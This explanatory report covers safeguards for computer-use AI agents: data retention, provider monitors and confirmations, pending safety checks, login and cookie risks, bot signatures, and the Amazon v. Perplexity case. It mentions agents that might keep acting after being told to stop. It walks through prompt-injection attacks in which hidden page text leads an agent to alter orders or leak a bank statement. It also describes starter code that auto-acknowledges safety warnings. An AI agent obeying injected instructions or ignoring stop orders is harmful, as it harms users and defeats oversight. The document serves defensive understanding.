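| Claude Managed Agents | Transcripts until the customer deletes them | No, except for some self-hosted agents |

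#### What "zero" leaves out

Zero retention has exceptions on both platforms. Under every retention arrangement, OpenAI keeps images, including screenshots from the computer tool, for manual review if its scan flags them as possible child sexual abuse material.

OpenAI may also make a model ineligible for zero retention for particular customers, after telling them in writing. It may then keep their content in encrypted logs that staff can't review unless the law requires it. If OpenAI considers it necessary to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it can instead keep flagged content and have people read it. A zero-retention agreement therefore may not cover every future model.

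Anthropic may keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag them. Under zero retention, Anthropic still keeps the classifiers' results for unflagged content, so it may have a record of a check but not the screenshot that was checked.

#### Why the newest Claude models are different

Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Claude Fable and Claude Mythos as models that require at least 30 days of data retention because of their greater potential for misuse. If an organisation with only zero data retention sends a request to Fable 5, the API returns an error. The organisation can turn on 30-day retention in one workspace without changing the others.

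This affects computer use because Fable 5.2 is Anthropic's strongest generally available model for it. A customer that needs zero retention can use Claude Opus 5.5, whose partial score on OSWorld 2.1 was about two points lower. The gap in fully completed tasks could be larger, but for many jobs, keeping screenshots out of Anthropic's storage is probably worth the weaker performance.

Anthropic is temporarily offering eligible organisations zero retention with all three Fable models for internal business applications. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon holds the 30-day records instead of the model's developer.

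By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the retained conversations. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that a small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and that each access goes into a log they can't alter.

Anthropic's arrangement for US health data covers its computer use tool but not its browser use tool. The API doesn't block requests that include the browser tool, so a hospital that chose it to save tokens could send patient data outside the arrangement without getting an error. The hospital has to use its own software to keep patient data out of the browser tool.

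### Privacy and oversight

#### The case for keeping more

Some misuse is hard to recognise from a single request. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping that one will work. Any one of them might look like an ordinary mistake, but together they form a clear pattern. Requests from someone using stolen credentials may also look normal until they are compared with how the account's owner usually works.

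OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds a risk specific to agents, which might continue to act after being told to stop. Checks on single requests can catch some of these problems because a harness often includes the earlier steps in each new request. But these checks can't connect a task with something that happened on another account or the week before.

Stored records also help the provider investigate errors. If a user complains that a hosted agent booked the wrong date, the provider can check the screenshots to find out whether the model misread the calendar or the website changed the booking. Without the screenshots, the provider may have only the user's description of what happened.

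#### The case for keeping less

A screenshot captures whatever is on the screen. An agent that looks up one insurance claim may capture a list with the names and injuries of ten other people, none of whom agreed to share this information with the provider. Storing the image for 30 days creates another copy that someone could steal or demand in a lawsuit.

Companies that handle sensitive information may also have legal duties that rule this out. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many regulated businesses had difficulty with its 30-day rule. Some have strict rules about who may see legal files or reports on drug safety, and their own staff already have the necessary clearance. Adding a company that stores their data can also require them to notify all their customers and change contracts.

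#### Separating storage from detection

OpenAI and Anthropic are both trying to monitor patterns without keeping readable customer data themselves. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted their policies in August, but soon afterwards Anthropic announced an approach similar to OpenAI's.

OpenAI's system is called Private Safety Processing. For customers with zero retention, the content stays in storage that the customer controls, and automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. A customer that thinks the alert is mistaken can share the content with OpenAI.

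Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can also keep the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated systems analyse recent activity and send alerts to the customer's staff, so Anthropic's employees do not need to read the content. Anthropic planned to make the system broadly available in autumn 2026.

These designs answer much of the privacy objection. They should work well for a bank that wants to know whether someone has stolen an employee's credentials, because the bank has a strong reason to investigate. They are weaker if the customer itself is misusing the model, since the customer's own staff review the evidence. OpenAI would know the category of the problem, but it would have more trouble telling a false alarm from a real one without seeing the content.

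#### More storage doesn't create more observations

In the garage example, OpenAI never received the warning about the closing date, so it would have no record of it whether it kept the script's one line of text for 30 days or ten years. For customer-run agents, what the harness returns may therefore matter more than how long the provider stores it.

A customer could return screenshots only from before and after each important step. This would give the model and the provider's automated checks a better chance of noticing a mistake without sending the provider every screen. The screenshots would still expose some personal data, so the customer should also hide details the task doesn't need.

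Even a complete record can be interpreted in different ways, and an automated monitor may flag a legitimate payment or miss a fraudulent one. If a provider's agents carried out a million twelve-action tasks in a day, they would also produce up to 12 million screen states, too many for people to review.

One solution is to have a model summarise the activity. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) describes how Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then summarises those summaries, so that reviewers can look for patterns across many of them. The paper calls this early research. A summary can make a suspicious account easier to find, but it may omit a click that is needed to explain what happened.

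Someone also has to check the records soon enough to act on them. Anthropic detected some of its own models' unintended actions in 2026 only long after they happened, even though it ran the agents itself.

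## How the provider can pause or block an action

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a particular pair of running shoes in size 42 if they cost less than $120. The provider can act at several points to prevent a bad purchase before the shop charges the user's card. Its model can refuse the task. A classifier (a program that sorts its input into categories such as "harmless" and "suspicious") can flag a screenshot before the model responds to it, and another check can examine the click the model proposes. If the provider runs the harness, it can hold the click until a person approves it. If it runs the environment, it can block the shop's website. The provider can also suspend the account.

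The table shows which arrangements give the provider each of these powers. A provider may have a power and not use it.

| Intervention by the provider | Provider-hosted agent | Provider's app on the user's device | Customer-run agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal by the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Classifier on the model's input | Yes | Yes | Yes, for whatever the customer sends |
| Check on the proposed action | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the customer's harness can ignore the result |
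| Pause in the harness | Yes | Yes | No |
| Block in the environment | Yes | Partly, through the app's own browser or permissions | No |
| Suspension of the account | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some products are partly provider-hosted and partly customer-run. With OpenAI's *Agents API*, a developer can supply the sandbox while OpenAI runs the harness. OpenAI could then pause the agent but couldn't block the developer's machine from reaching a website.

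### Refusals

A refusal works in every arrangement because the harness never receives an action request to execute. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that Operator refused harmful tasks, such as ordering regulated chemicals, and some lawful tasks in which a mistake could be very costly, such as bank transfers and share trading.

In OpenAI's tests, Operator refused 97% of tasks that involved illicit activities. OpenAI reported in May 2025 that a version based on its o3 model refused all of them and wrongly refused 13% of acceptable requests, down from 30%.

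Refusals don't protect the shoe buyer from ordinary mistakes. The request is harmless, so the model should accept it, but it may still put the wrong size, 43, in the basket.

Developers can also weaken refusals, because they write the system message (the standing instructions the model receives along with the user's request). When OpenAI offered Operator's model to developers in March 2025, it warned that controlling this message would make it easier to get the model to take forbidden actions.

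### Pauses and blocks in a hosted agent

OpenAI gave Operator several safeguards besides refusals because, during a purchase, the user may want something harmful, the model may make a mistake, or the website may attack the agent.

#### Operator's monitor

Operator's main defence against prompt injection was a monitor that checked its screenshots. For example, a product review on a shop's page might contain an instruction to send the order to a different address. If the monitor flagged the page, the task paused, and the user saw a warning and chose whether to continue. Because the monitor was separate from the agent's model, it could catch an attack that had already fooled the model.

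After testers found new attacks, OpenAI updated the monitor and raised the share of attacks it caught from 79% to 99% in one day. The monitor ran on OpenAI's side, so users didn't have to install the update.

#### Watch mode

OpenAI's Operator had a "watch mode" for sites where a mistake could do more harm, such as email services. If the user became inactive or left the page, the agent paused until they came back. This helped against both mistakes and attacks, but only if the user paid attention.

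#### Confirmations

Operator was also supposed to pause for the user's confirmation before it completed a purchase, sent an email or did anything else that affected the outside world. It relied on its model to trigger the pause, so it sometimes failed to stop. In a test of 607 tasks, it paused in 92% of the cases that needed confirmation. The o3 version paused in 94%, including every financial transaction in the test.

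OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90%. Confirmations are less dependable against an attack, because a model that has accepted a malicious instruction may also fail to ask the user for confirmation.

#### What the late-2026 cloud browser documents

OpenAI also kept Operator away from websites that could enable activities its policies prohibit. In ChatGPT Work's cloud browser, users have more say over which sites the agent opens. OpenAI offers three settings:

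- **Always ask:** the user reviews every request to open a new website.
- **Auto approve:** ChatGPT reviews the address and asks only if it seems unsafe.
- **Always allow:** the agent can open any site, which OpenAI advises against.

Users can also allow or block individual sites. Allowing the shoe shop doesn't authorise a payment there, so the agent should still ask for confirmation before it places the order.

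| Safeguard | Operator in 2025 | ChatGPT Work's cloud browser in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation before hard-to-reverse actions | Documented | Documented |
| User approval of new websites | Not documented | Documented, and on by default |
| Monitor that pauses on a suspicious screen | Documented | Not documented |
| Watch mode | Documented | Not documented |

The cloud browser may still have a monitor. OpenAI says it tests for prompt injection and has safeguards, and a help page for users might not list them all. OpenAI also still uses a second model for at least one kind of check, the review of sign-in requests.

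OpenAI dropped watch mode, possibly because an agent that paused whenever nobody was watching couldn't work overnight. Without watch mode, the remaining confirmations are more important, since they may be all the user sees before an order goes through.

### Three ways to warn a customer-run agent

If a company builds a shopping app and runs the agent itself, its own harness operates the browser, so the provider can't pause a click. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each try instead to influence the purchase through their model's response.

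#### Anthropic steers the model

If classifiers scanning returned screenshots find a possible prompt injection, Anthropic steers Claude to check whether the instruction came from the user before acting on it.

For example, the shop's page might contain hidden instructions for shopping assistants to add a $50 gift card. If the steering works, Claude asks the user about the gift card instead of requesting a click. The app then has no action to execute, so the purchase pauses even if the app's developers never wrote code for handling warnings.

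Claude could still wrongly conclude that the instruction was genuine. An app that runs unattended may also have nobody to answer a question. Anthropic gives this as an example of why a customer might ask its support team to turn the protection off. A developer could even have the app reply "continue" to every question, which would defeat the purpose of asking.

#### OpenAI attaches safety checks

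OpenAI returns the proposed action together with one or more pending safety checks, which are warnings that the customer's harness should handle before it acts. Microsoft's *Use the computer use tool for agents (Preview)* describes three, as they worked with the preview model that OpenAI has since retired:

| Code | What triggers the warning | What the customer should do |
|---|---|---|
| `malicious_instructions` | The screenshot appears to contain an attack | Have the user review the action |
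| `irrelevant_domain` | The site doesn't seem to fit the conversation | Have the user review the action |
| `sensitive_domain` | The agent is on a sensitive site | Make sure the user is watching |

The second and third checks use the page's address, which the customer can choose not to send. If the shopping app sent only screenshots, OpenAI couldn't run the address check that might flag a move from the shoe shop to an unrelated gift card site.

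The third check resembles Operator's watch mode, except that the customer has to build the pause. Microsoft suggests measuring whether the user is actively engaged with the application.

OpenAI still uses pending safety checks with its current computer tool. Its sample program stops when it receives one, and OpenAI tells developers to add a human approval step only if their application can handle it.

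#### Google returns a decision

Google's safety system can attach a `safety_decision` to an action. It classifies the action as allowed, as needing confirmation or as blocked. For the payment click, part of the response might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "click",
  "arguments": {
    "x": 610,
    "y": 710,
    "intent": "Click Place order to buy the shoes.",
    "safety_decision": {
      "decision": "require_confirmation",
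      "explanation": "This click completes a purchase."
    }
  }
}
```

The harness should then ask the user. If the user agrees, the harness executes the click and includes an acknowledgement in the result. If the decision is "blocked", Google tells the customer to halt or handle the interruption.

Google has seven categories of policy for these decisions:

- financial transactions
- changes to sensitive records, such as health or government data
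- other changes to data, including deletion and sharing
- emails and chat messages
- new accounts
- cookie banners and privacy prompts
- legal terms and agreements

Customers can turn off some confirmation categories. A company whose agent archives old log files might turn off the category for ordinary data changes, because having to confirm every file would make the agent useless. Google treats this setting as a preference, and the model may still require confirmation in some cases.

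Prompt injection detection is separate. Google leaves it off unless the customer enables it, while Anthropic's scan is on by default. This difference probably matters most for small teams that keep the default settings, because they are the least likely to have built their own detector.

### What happens if the harness ignores the warning

A pending safety check or a `safety_decision` arrives with the action request, which includes the coordinates of the click. The customer's harness can therefore execute the click even if no one reads the warning.

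With OpenAI's tool, the customer acknowledges a warning in the same message that returns the next screenshot:

```json
{
  "type": "computer_call_output",
  "call_id": "call_31",
  "acknowledged_safety_checks": [
    { "id": "check_04", "code": "malicious_instructions" }
  ],
  "output": {
    "type": "computer_screenshot",
    "image_url": "(the screen after the click)"
  }
}
```

By the time OpenAI receives this acknowledgement, the harness has already clicked. A carefully built harness prompts the user before clicking, but OpenAI can't tell from the acknowledgement whether it did.

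A developer can easily skip this step by using published starter code. Steel's *Drive a browser with OpenAI Computer Use* includes starter programs that acknowledge every safety check automatically. Steel recommends human approval in production, but a developer has to change the program to get it. Steel also tells developers that a call won't take effect until they acknowledge its checks, but its own code performs the click first, then sends the acknowledgement to OpenAI with the resulting screenshot.

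Google's examples have a similar weakness. The basic sample loop executes actions without checking for a `safety_decision`, and developers have to add the code for handling one from a separate snippet. The confirmation function in that snippet is clearly a placeholder. It prints the warning and returns "CONTINUE" without waiting for an answer, so an app that kept it would approve every purchase.

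#### The provider can withhold the next step

OpenAI can go further and reject a request if the customer doesn't acknowledge a safety check. In *Computer tool has unacknowledged safety check*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reported that the API had rejected a request with that error. The agent was working directly in Windows, and the error usually appeared when it had to click an icon. The developer asked how to make the agent ignore the problem and continue.

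The rejection did not depend on the developer's harness, because OpenAI computes each action request and can refuse to produce the next one. To continue the task with that model, the customer must either satisfy OpenAI's condition or start again in a new conversation.

How much this helps depends on when the warning appears. Suppose a purchase takes 12 actions, one per response, and the last is the payment click. If OpenAI attaches a warning to action 8 and the harness executes it without acknowledging the warning, the app never receives actions 9 to 12 and the shop never gets the order. If the first warning comes with action 12, the shop may already have taken the money by the time OpenAI refuses to continue.

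A provider can avoid this problem by holding back the suspicious response. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes how the company can delay responses for users who may be violating its policies while it runs additional checks. If the checks fail, the customer receives nothing. If a provider treated payment clicks this way, the harness would have no click to execute.

There is a good argument against routinely withholding responses. Classifiers make mistakes, and the provider may know too little to tell a legitimate purchase from a fraudulent one. A warning lets the customer continue after a false alarm, while a withheld response interrupts the work. Withholding probably makes most sense when the provider is confident and the harm would be serious, while warnings probably suit cases that a user can easily judge.

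### One purchase through both arrangements

The shoe purchase goes through much the same web pages in ChatGPT's cloud browser and in the shopping app.

In the cloud browser, the model accepts the request because it is harmless. ChatGPT asks permission to open the shop's site, and the user agrees. The agent finds the shoes for $96, chooses a size and adds them to the basket. The user signs in to an account with a saved card and address, and the agent continues to the order page. Delivery brings the total to $104.

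Before making the click that would place the order, ChatGPT asks the user for confirmation in the chat, giving the size, total and delivery address. The user sees that the agent has chosen size 43, and the user says no. OpenAI's harness hasn't sent the click, so the shop has no order to cancel.

In the shopping app, the model may accept the same request and choose the same wrong size. The app doesn't need OpenAI's permission to open the shop, because the app's developers set the rules for websites. If the order page also contains suspicious text and OpenAI's classifier flags the screenshot, the model returns the payment click with a pending safety check.

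If the developers have built a confirmation screen, the app shows the user the order and the warning. The user notices the wrong size and cancels, as in the cloud browser. If the developers copied Steel's starter settings, the app clicks immediately and acknowledges the warning afterwards, so the user doesn't discover the wrong size until the shoes arrive.

Without the suspicious text, there might be no warning. OpenAI's three documented checks cover attacks, unexpected sites and sensitive sites, but not a wrong size. The model might still ask a question before the payment, as Operator's model was trained to do, but the app's developers can't rely on that, so they need a rule in their own harness that requires approval for every purchase.

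### Batches and scripts

#### Why each action needs its own check

As with the insurer's invoices, a user who approves only the first action in a batch might not know that a later one commits them. On the order page, the model might return this batch:

1. Tick the box that accepts the shop's terms.
2. Click "Place order".
3. Take a screenshot.

OpenAI tells developers to stop a batch before the first action that needs confirmation. In this batch, that may be ticking the box, because Google has a policy against accepting legal terms without the user and Anthropic recommends that a person confirm them.

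OpenAI allows one confirmation to cover several risky actions if they are imminent and well defined. For example, the app could ask the user once whether to accept the shop's terms and pay $104 for these shoes. It shouldn't ask for permission to do "whatever is needed to finish the order", because the user can't know what that will include.

Google attaches its decision to an individual action, while OpenAI attaches its checks to a call, which can now contain several actions. An OpenAI warning may therefore not identify the action that caused it, so the safest response is to pause before running any action in the call.

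#### Why a script needs limits where it runs

A script can make many purchases after a single check. Suppose the user doesn't mind which shop the shoes come from, and the model writes:

```python
for shop in shops:
    page.goto(shop)
    if in_stock(page, size=42) and price(page) < 120:
        page.get_by_role("button", name="Buy now").click()
```

The script has no instruction to stop after the first purchase. If four shops have the shoes in stock and offer one-click ordering, it buys four pairs.

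A provider could run a classifier on the script before returning it, and the classifier might detect the missing instruction. But the provider couldn't know how many shops have the shoes, or interrupt the loop after the second purchase.

The environment that runs the script therefore has to enforce the limits, as it did for the insurer's invoices. For the shoes, the developers could replace direct access to the page with a purchase function that works only once. A payment card with a $120 limit would be a second safeguard, since it would decline the charge for a second pair even if the purchase function had a fault.

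OpenAI's sample program pauses for approval before running each script. OpenAI calls this a conservative demonstration and warns developers that they also need rules for individual actions.

### Suspending an account

A provider can stop serving a customer, wherever the agent runs. OpenAI says it sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. If an organisation repeatedly sends requests it rates as high-risk, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the organisation loses access to the model.

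This could shut down an app for everyone because of one person. To avoid that, the customer can attach a `safety_identifier` to each request, a code that stays the same for each end user. OpenAI can then block that person without blocking the other users. It recommends making the code from a scrambled version of an email address or internal ID, so that it doesn't receive the personal details.

OpenAI says it currently can't unblock an identifier, so a mistaken block could be permanent. The customer has to prevent a blocked person from opening another account. OpenAI currently connects these blocks to suspicious biological or chemical activity, so they may not apply to someone who uses a shopping agent for fraud.

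Suspension is too slow to prevent a single purchase, and it doesn't stop a script that is already running. It works better against repeated abuse, such as an agent placing thousands of fraudulent orders. OpenAI also used rate limits for this purpose with Operator. The limits slow large-scale abuse without requiring OpenAI to judge each order.

The provider can also limit who gets access. OpenAI initially offered Operator's model only to selected developers, and Microsoft requires customers to apply for the preview. Screening can exclude some careless or dishonest customers, but it doesn't help the provider stop a bad click by an approved customer.

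### Customers can set stricter rules

The provider has less control over a customer-run agent, but that doesn't necessarily make the agent less safe. The customer knows its own business and can set rules that would make no sense for everyone else.

An insurer might use an agent to replace shoes that a customer lost with their luggage. The insurer knows the approved value of the claim and which shops it has contracts with, so its harness could reject any order above that value, allow only three shops and require a second employee to approve purchases over $500. OpenAI couldn't impose these rules on every ChatGPT user, and a general classifier wouldn't detect that a $140 order was too high for a $120 claim.

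Like the driver that accepts only listed claim numbers, the harness would apply these limits even when the model makes a mistake.

This argument is strong for companies with good developers and a well-defined task, but much weaker for someone who copies a sample program and keeps the default settings. That person has the model's built-in safeguards and any warnings the provider returns, but the program may fail to pause before a payment. Most people who want an agent to shop for them would be safer with a hosted one, though a company that handles the same kind of purchase every day could build something better.

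### Duties the provider sets by contract

Where a provider can't control what happens in the customer's software, it can still impose duties as a condition of use.

OpenAI's usage policies apply to all its services. In its guidelines for Operator, OpenAI also banned fraud, spam, impersonation without consent, and misleading people about how much of an interaction was handled by an agent. Users couldn't illegally automate investment decisions or other high-stakes choices with Operator. The shopping app's provider could refuse a request to impersonate a buyer if the model recognised the impersonation, but it couldn't check what the app's staff told the shop by phone.

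Anthropic requires customers who offer computer use in their own products to tell end users about the relevant risks and get their consent before enabling it. The shopping app's developers would have to explain that a web page might mislead the agent, and that the agent might buy the wrong thing. They write and display this notice themselves, so Anthropic may never see it. If they buried it in a long list of terms, Anthropic might find out only after a complaint.

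Google directs developers to its prohibited use policy and the additional terms for its API. It also recommends against using the tool for critical decisions, sensitive data or actions where serious errors can't be corrected, though developers can ignore a recommendation more easily than a block.

These duties give the provider grounds to act after a breach and give an honest customer a reason to build the missing safeguards, but they don't stop a dishonest customer. For example, OpenAI forbids users to bypass its safety measures, and a harness that acknowledges every warning without showing it to anyone arguably bypasses them. If each acknowledgement arrived within a second of the warning, OpenAI could reasonably suspect that nobody was reading the warnings, but the harness would already have executed the clicks.

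## Logins, website access and what a hijacked agent can reach

If a hijacked agent gets past every check, the damage depends on what its browser can open. Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to compare printer prices, and one shop's page contains hidden instructions to open the bookkeeper's email, find the latest bank statement and paste it into the shop's feedback form. The agent follows them, and no monitor or confirmation request stops it. Whether the shop gets the statement then depends on where the agent runs.

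### One attack in four places

In a hosted browser without logins, the agent opens the webmail site and finds a login page. It can't sign in by itself, so it has no statement to copy. ChatGPT Work's cloud browser worked roughly this way when it launched in July 2026. The agent could still leak what it knows from the task, including any attached files and the user profile that Shlok found at the start of each task. Connected apps are a bigger exception, because if the bookkeeper has linked Gmail to ChatGPT, the agent can search the mailbox without using the browser.

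The attack is much more likely to work in a hosted browser with saved sessions. If the bookkeeper signed in to webmail last week for another task, the agent may still have access to the inbox. By default, ChatGPT asks before visiting a new website, but the bookkeeper may have already allowed the webmail site. The agent could also use the mailbox to get into other accounts, because many sites send password reset links by email. An email login is therefore one of the riskiest to leave saved in an agent's browser.

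The firm decides what an agent on an isolated machine can reach. A virtual machine with a fresh browser and no mail login would stop this attack. But if a developer had shared a folder of bank statements with the machine for another task, the agent could find the statement there. If the machine was on the office network, the agent could also open internal websites that a hosted browser can't reach.

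The bookkeeper's own browser probably has the inbox open in another tab, and the bank, the payroll service and the office router's settings page may be one click away. The provider's app can restrict the agent to approved sites, but if that restriction fails, the agent has nearly the same access as the bookkeeper.

The table shows what a hijacked agent could reach if the provider's site permissions and confirmations failed.

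| Arrangement | Accounts | Files | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted browser without logins | Connected apps only | Files attached to the task or saved in the provider's virtual machine | Public internet |
| Hosted browser with saved sessions | Connected apps and every site where the cloud browser is still signed in | The same files, plus those in the signed-in accounts | Public internet |
| Isolated machine run by the customer | Accounts the customer signed in to on that machine | Files the customer put there, plus those in the signed-in accounts | Whatever the customer's firewall allows |
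| User's own signed-in browser | Every site where the user is signed in | Files in those accounts, and local files if the agent's software can upload them | Public internet, plus internal sites and devices the computer can reach |

The browsers built into the ChatGPT and Claude desktop apps fall between the last two rows. They run on the user's computer but start with their own logins.

### Signing in through ChatGPT's cloud browser

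Suppose the bookkeeper also wants the agent to match invoices in the firm's online accounting software, a task OpenAI suggests for the cloud browser. The agent pauses at the login page while a separate review model checks the request for phishing. ChatGPT then shows the form that keeps the password from the agent's model. The form includes the website's address and a preview, and the bookkeeper can also inspect the live page before typing. The bookkeeper may need to enter a security code as well as a username and password. Password managers work with the form, according to Notebookcheck.

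The phishing check matters because a hijacked agent could lead the user to a fake login page. People who would ignore a suspicious link in an email might trust a sign-in request that appears inside ChatGPT. OpenAI's guide doesn't give a detection rate for the review model, so the bookkeeper should still read the address. The form protects only what the user types into it, and OpenAI warns users never to paste passwords or security codes into the conversation.

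#### The cookie that stays behind

After a successful login, the website sends the browser a cookie, a string of characters that identifies the user. The browser includes the cookie with each later request, so the user doesn't have to enter the password again. The cloud browser keeps these cookies for future tasks.

The bookkeeper can clear cookies for one site or all sites by opening Settings in ChatGPT, selecting "Cloud browser" and then choosing "Cookies" under "Browser data". The bookkeeper will then have to sign in again the next time a task needs the account.

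Signing out of the accounting site on a laptop may not sign out the cloud browser, because each browser has its own cookie. Some websites have a button to sign out on all devices, which should normally end the cloud session too.

Voorhees found that the saved logins aren't tied to one device, so someone who broke into the bookkeeper's ChatGPT account could probably use them. Confirmations would offer little protection because the intruder would be answering them. A ChatGPT account with saved logins therefore needs at least as much protection as the most sensitive site it is signed in to.

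#### What hiding the password protects

If the password is hidden from the model, a hijacked agent can't reveal it, so an attacker can't try it on the bookkeeper's other accounts or use it after the session ends. Many sites also ask for the current password, which the agent doesn't know, before letting anyone change it.

But the agent doesn't need the password once it is signed in. The accounting site treats any request with the right cookie as coming from the bookkeeper. If a malicious invoice hijacks the agent, the agent could download the customer list or change a supplier's bank details. The security code wouldn't prevent this, because the bookkeeper has already entered it.

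Cookie theft is a separate danger. As Notebookcheck points out, a stolen cookie can be enough to get into an account without the password or second factor. A thief would first have to extract the cookie from the cloud browser, whereas a hijacked agent can use the logged-in session inside that browser.

As with the insurer's claims system, the firm can limit the damage by giving the agent an account with fewer rights, such as one that can view invoices but not edit payment details. After a yearly job, the bookkeeper can also clear the site's cookies.

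### How websites recognise an agent

Website operators may want to know whether a visitor is a person or an agent. The oldest way to check is the user-agent string, a short text that gives the name and version of the browser or bot. It is easy to fake because the sender can write anything in it.

Many sites also publish a robots.txt file asking bots to stay away from certain pages. A site can name a particular bot in the file, but this works only if the bot has a known name and its developer chooses to obey. Sites can also look for indirect signs of a bot, such as traffic from a data centre or a form filled in implausibly fast.

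#### Signed requests

The signatures on requests from OpenAI's cloud browser are more reliable. They use a method called Web Bot Auth, which is based on HTTP Message Signatures, a standard published as RFC 9421. According to OpenAI, each request carries three extra headers (lines of information sent along with a request):

- `Signature-Agent` gives the sender as chatgpt.com.
- `Signature-Input` lists the parts of the request that the signature covers.
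- `Signature` contains the signature, which OpenAI makes with its private key.

The website's check fails if someone changes a covered part of the request or signs it with a different key.

A website's owner can allow an agent into some parts of the site and block it from others. For example, a shop could let it view products but not use the checkout. HUMAN, a company that detects bots, has separate permission settings for agents.

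Genuine requests can still fail the check. Large websites often pass traffic through intermediate servers, and if one of them removes the headers, the request looks unsigned. OpenAI tells site owners to look for this when their site blocks the cloud browser by mistake.

A valid signature shows where a request came from, but not whether the user wanted it. When the printer shop's hidden text sends the bookkeeper's agent to the webmail site, that request has a valid signature too. A bank worried about hijacked agents would have to block the cloud browser or restrict what it can do.

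#### Websites that offer tools to agents

A website can offer functions for agents to call directly. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes support for WebMCP, a proposed standard for doing this. A shop might offer a function that updates the basket, so the agent wouldn't have to find and click the right buttons. These functions work in the desktop app's built-in browser and use the user's login there.

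Site tools may also increase what a hijacked agent can do, because they can include functions that the page itself doesn't have. OpenAI warns that this creates new risks of data theft and prompt injection. Before each call, ChatGPT reviews the tool and the information the tool would receive. It also asks for confirmation right before sharing sensitive information, even if the user has already approved the website.

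#### Agents in the user's own browser

An agent running in the user's own browser is harder to recognise because its requests come from the same computer and internet connection as the user's and carry the same cookies. Unless the agent's developer adds an identifier, the site may be able to detect the agent only by its behaviour.

This can help the user, since fewer sites will block the agent. But if a hijacked agent orders something on the user's account, the shop may have no reason to treat the order differently from one the user placed.

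### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been fighting in court over an agent of this kind. Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's computer and includes an Assistant that can shop for the user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant. Amazon alleges that Comet presented itself as Google Chrome, according to JD Supra's *Amazon Claims It's a Victim of AI Lockpicking*.

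In a letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) argued that this concealment interfered with its efforts to manage security risks, and cited reports that attackers could hijack Comet through prompt injection. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Perplexity said that users' credentials stayed on their own devices and that Amazon was more interested in showing people ads. Storing credentials locally makes passwords harder to steal from Perplexity, but it doesn't stop a hijacked Assistant from using accounts the user is already signed in to.

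Amazon has a commercial motive, since it has its own shopping assistants and benefits from keeping customers on its pages. Its security concern may still be valid, because it has to deal with the consequences if someone hijacks a customer's agent.

#### From the lawsuit to the appeal

Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. On March 9, 2026, a district court temporarily barred Comet's Assistant from customers' Amazon accounts. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) says the court thought Amazon would probably win because Amazon had not authorised the access, even if its customers had.

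The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on August 4. Its decision depended on which computer contacts Amazon. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group supporting Perplexity, had described the system in a brief to the court. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon. The Assistant, which also runs on that computer, analyses the page and sends information about it to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but never contact Amazon directly.

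Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers were active because they directed the Assistant inside customers' accounts. The judges held that receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not amount to entering Amazon's computers. They viewed the user as the one accessing Amazon and the Assistant as a tool. They also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

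#### Why the ruling may not protect hosted agents

In ChatGPT's cloud browser, a computer at OpenAI requests the page, so OpenAI lacks the main fact that protected Perplexity. It could still argue that the user accesses the site, because the user gives the agent its task. The court limited its decision to Comet and did not settle that question.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises AI companies to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the websites their agents use. A provider that hosts the browser can't follow this advice, so the ruling gives companies a legal reason to run agents on users' computers, where a hijacked agent can often reach more.

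Courts may also change how they distinguish a tool from its provider. Commenting on McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, Eric Goldman expects courts to look more closely at how much an agent's developer does for its users. He also asks whether Amazon could now pursue the users. The judges noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

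#### Amazon turns to its terms of service

On September 10, 2026, the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lawsuit. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Amazon now relied more on contract law than on hacking law. The August ruling concerned only the temporary ban, so the lawsuit continues.

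Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, a new AI agent from Meta, the day before. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reported that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, and Meta had declined. People who sent Muse to the store then saw a message that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating Amazon's Conditions of Use. Amazon could not use robots.txt to exclude Muse because Muse had no user-agent name to list, as Manic explained in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026).

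Amazon also said that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse keeps passwords and payment details in secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them. Like OpenAI's sign-in form, this doesn't stop the agent from misusing a login it can use.

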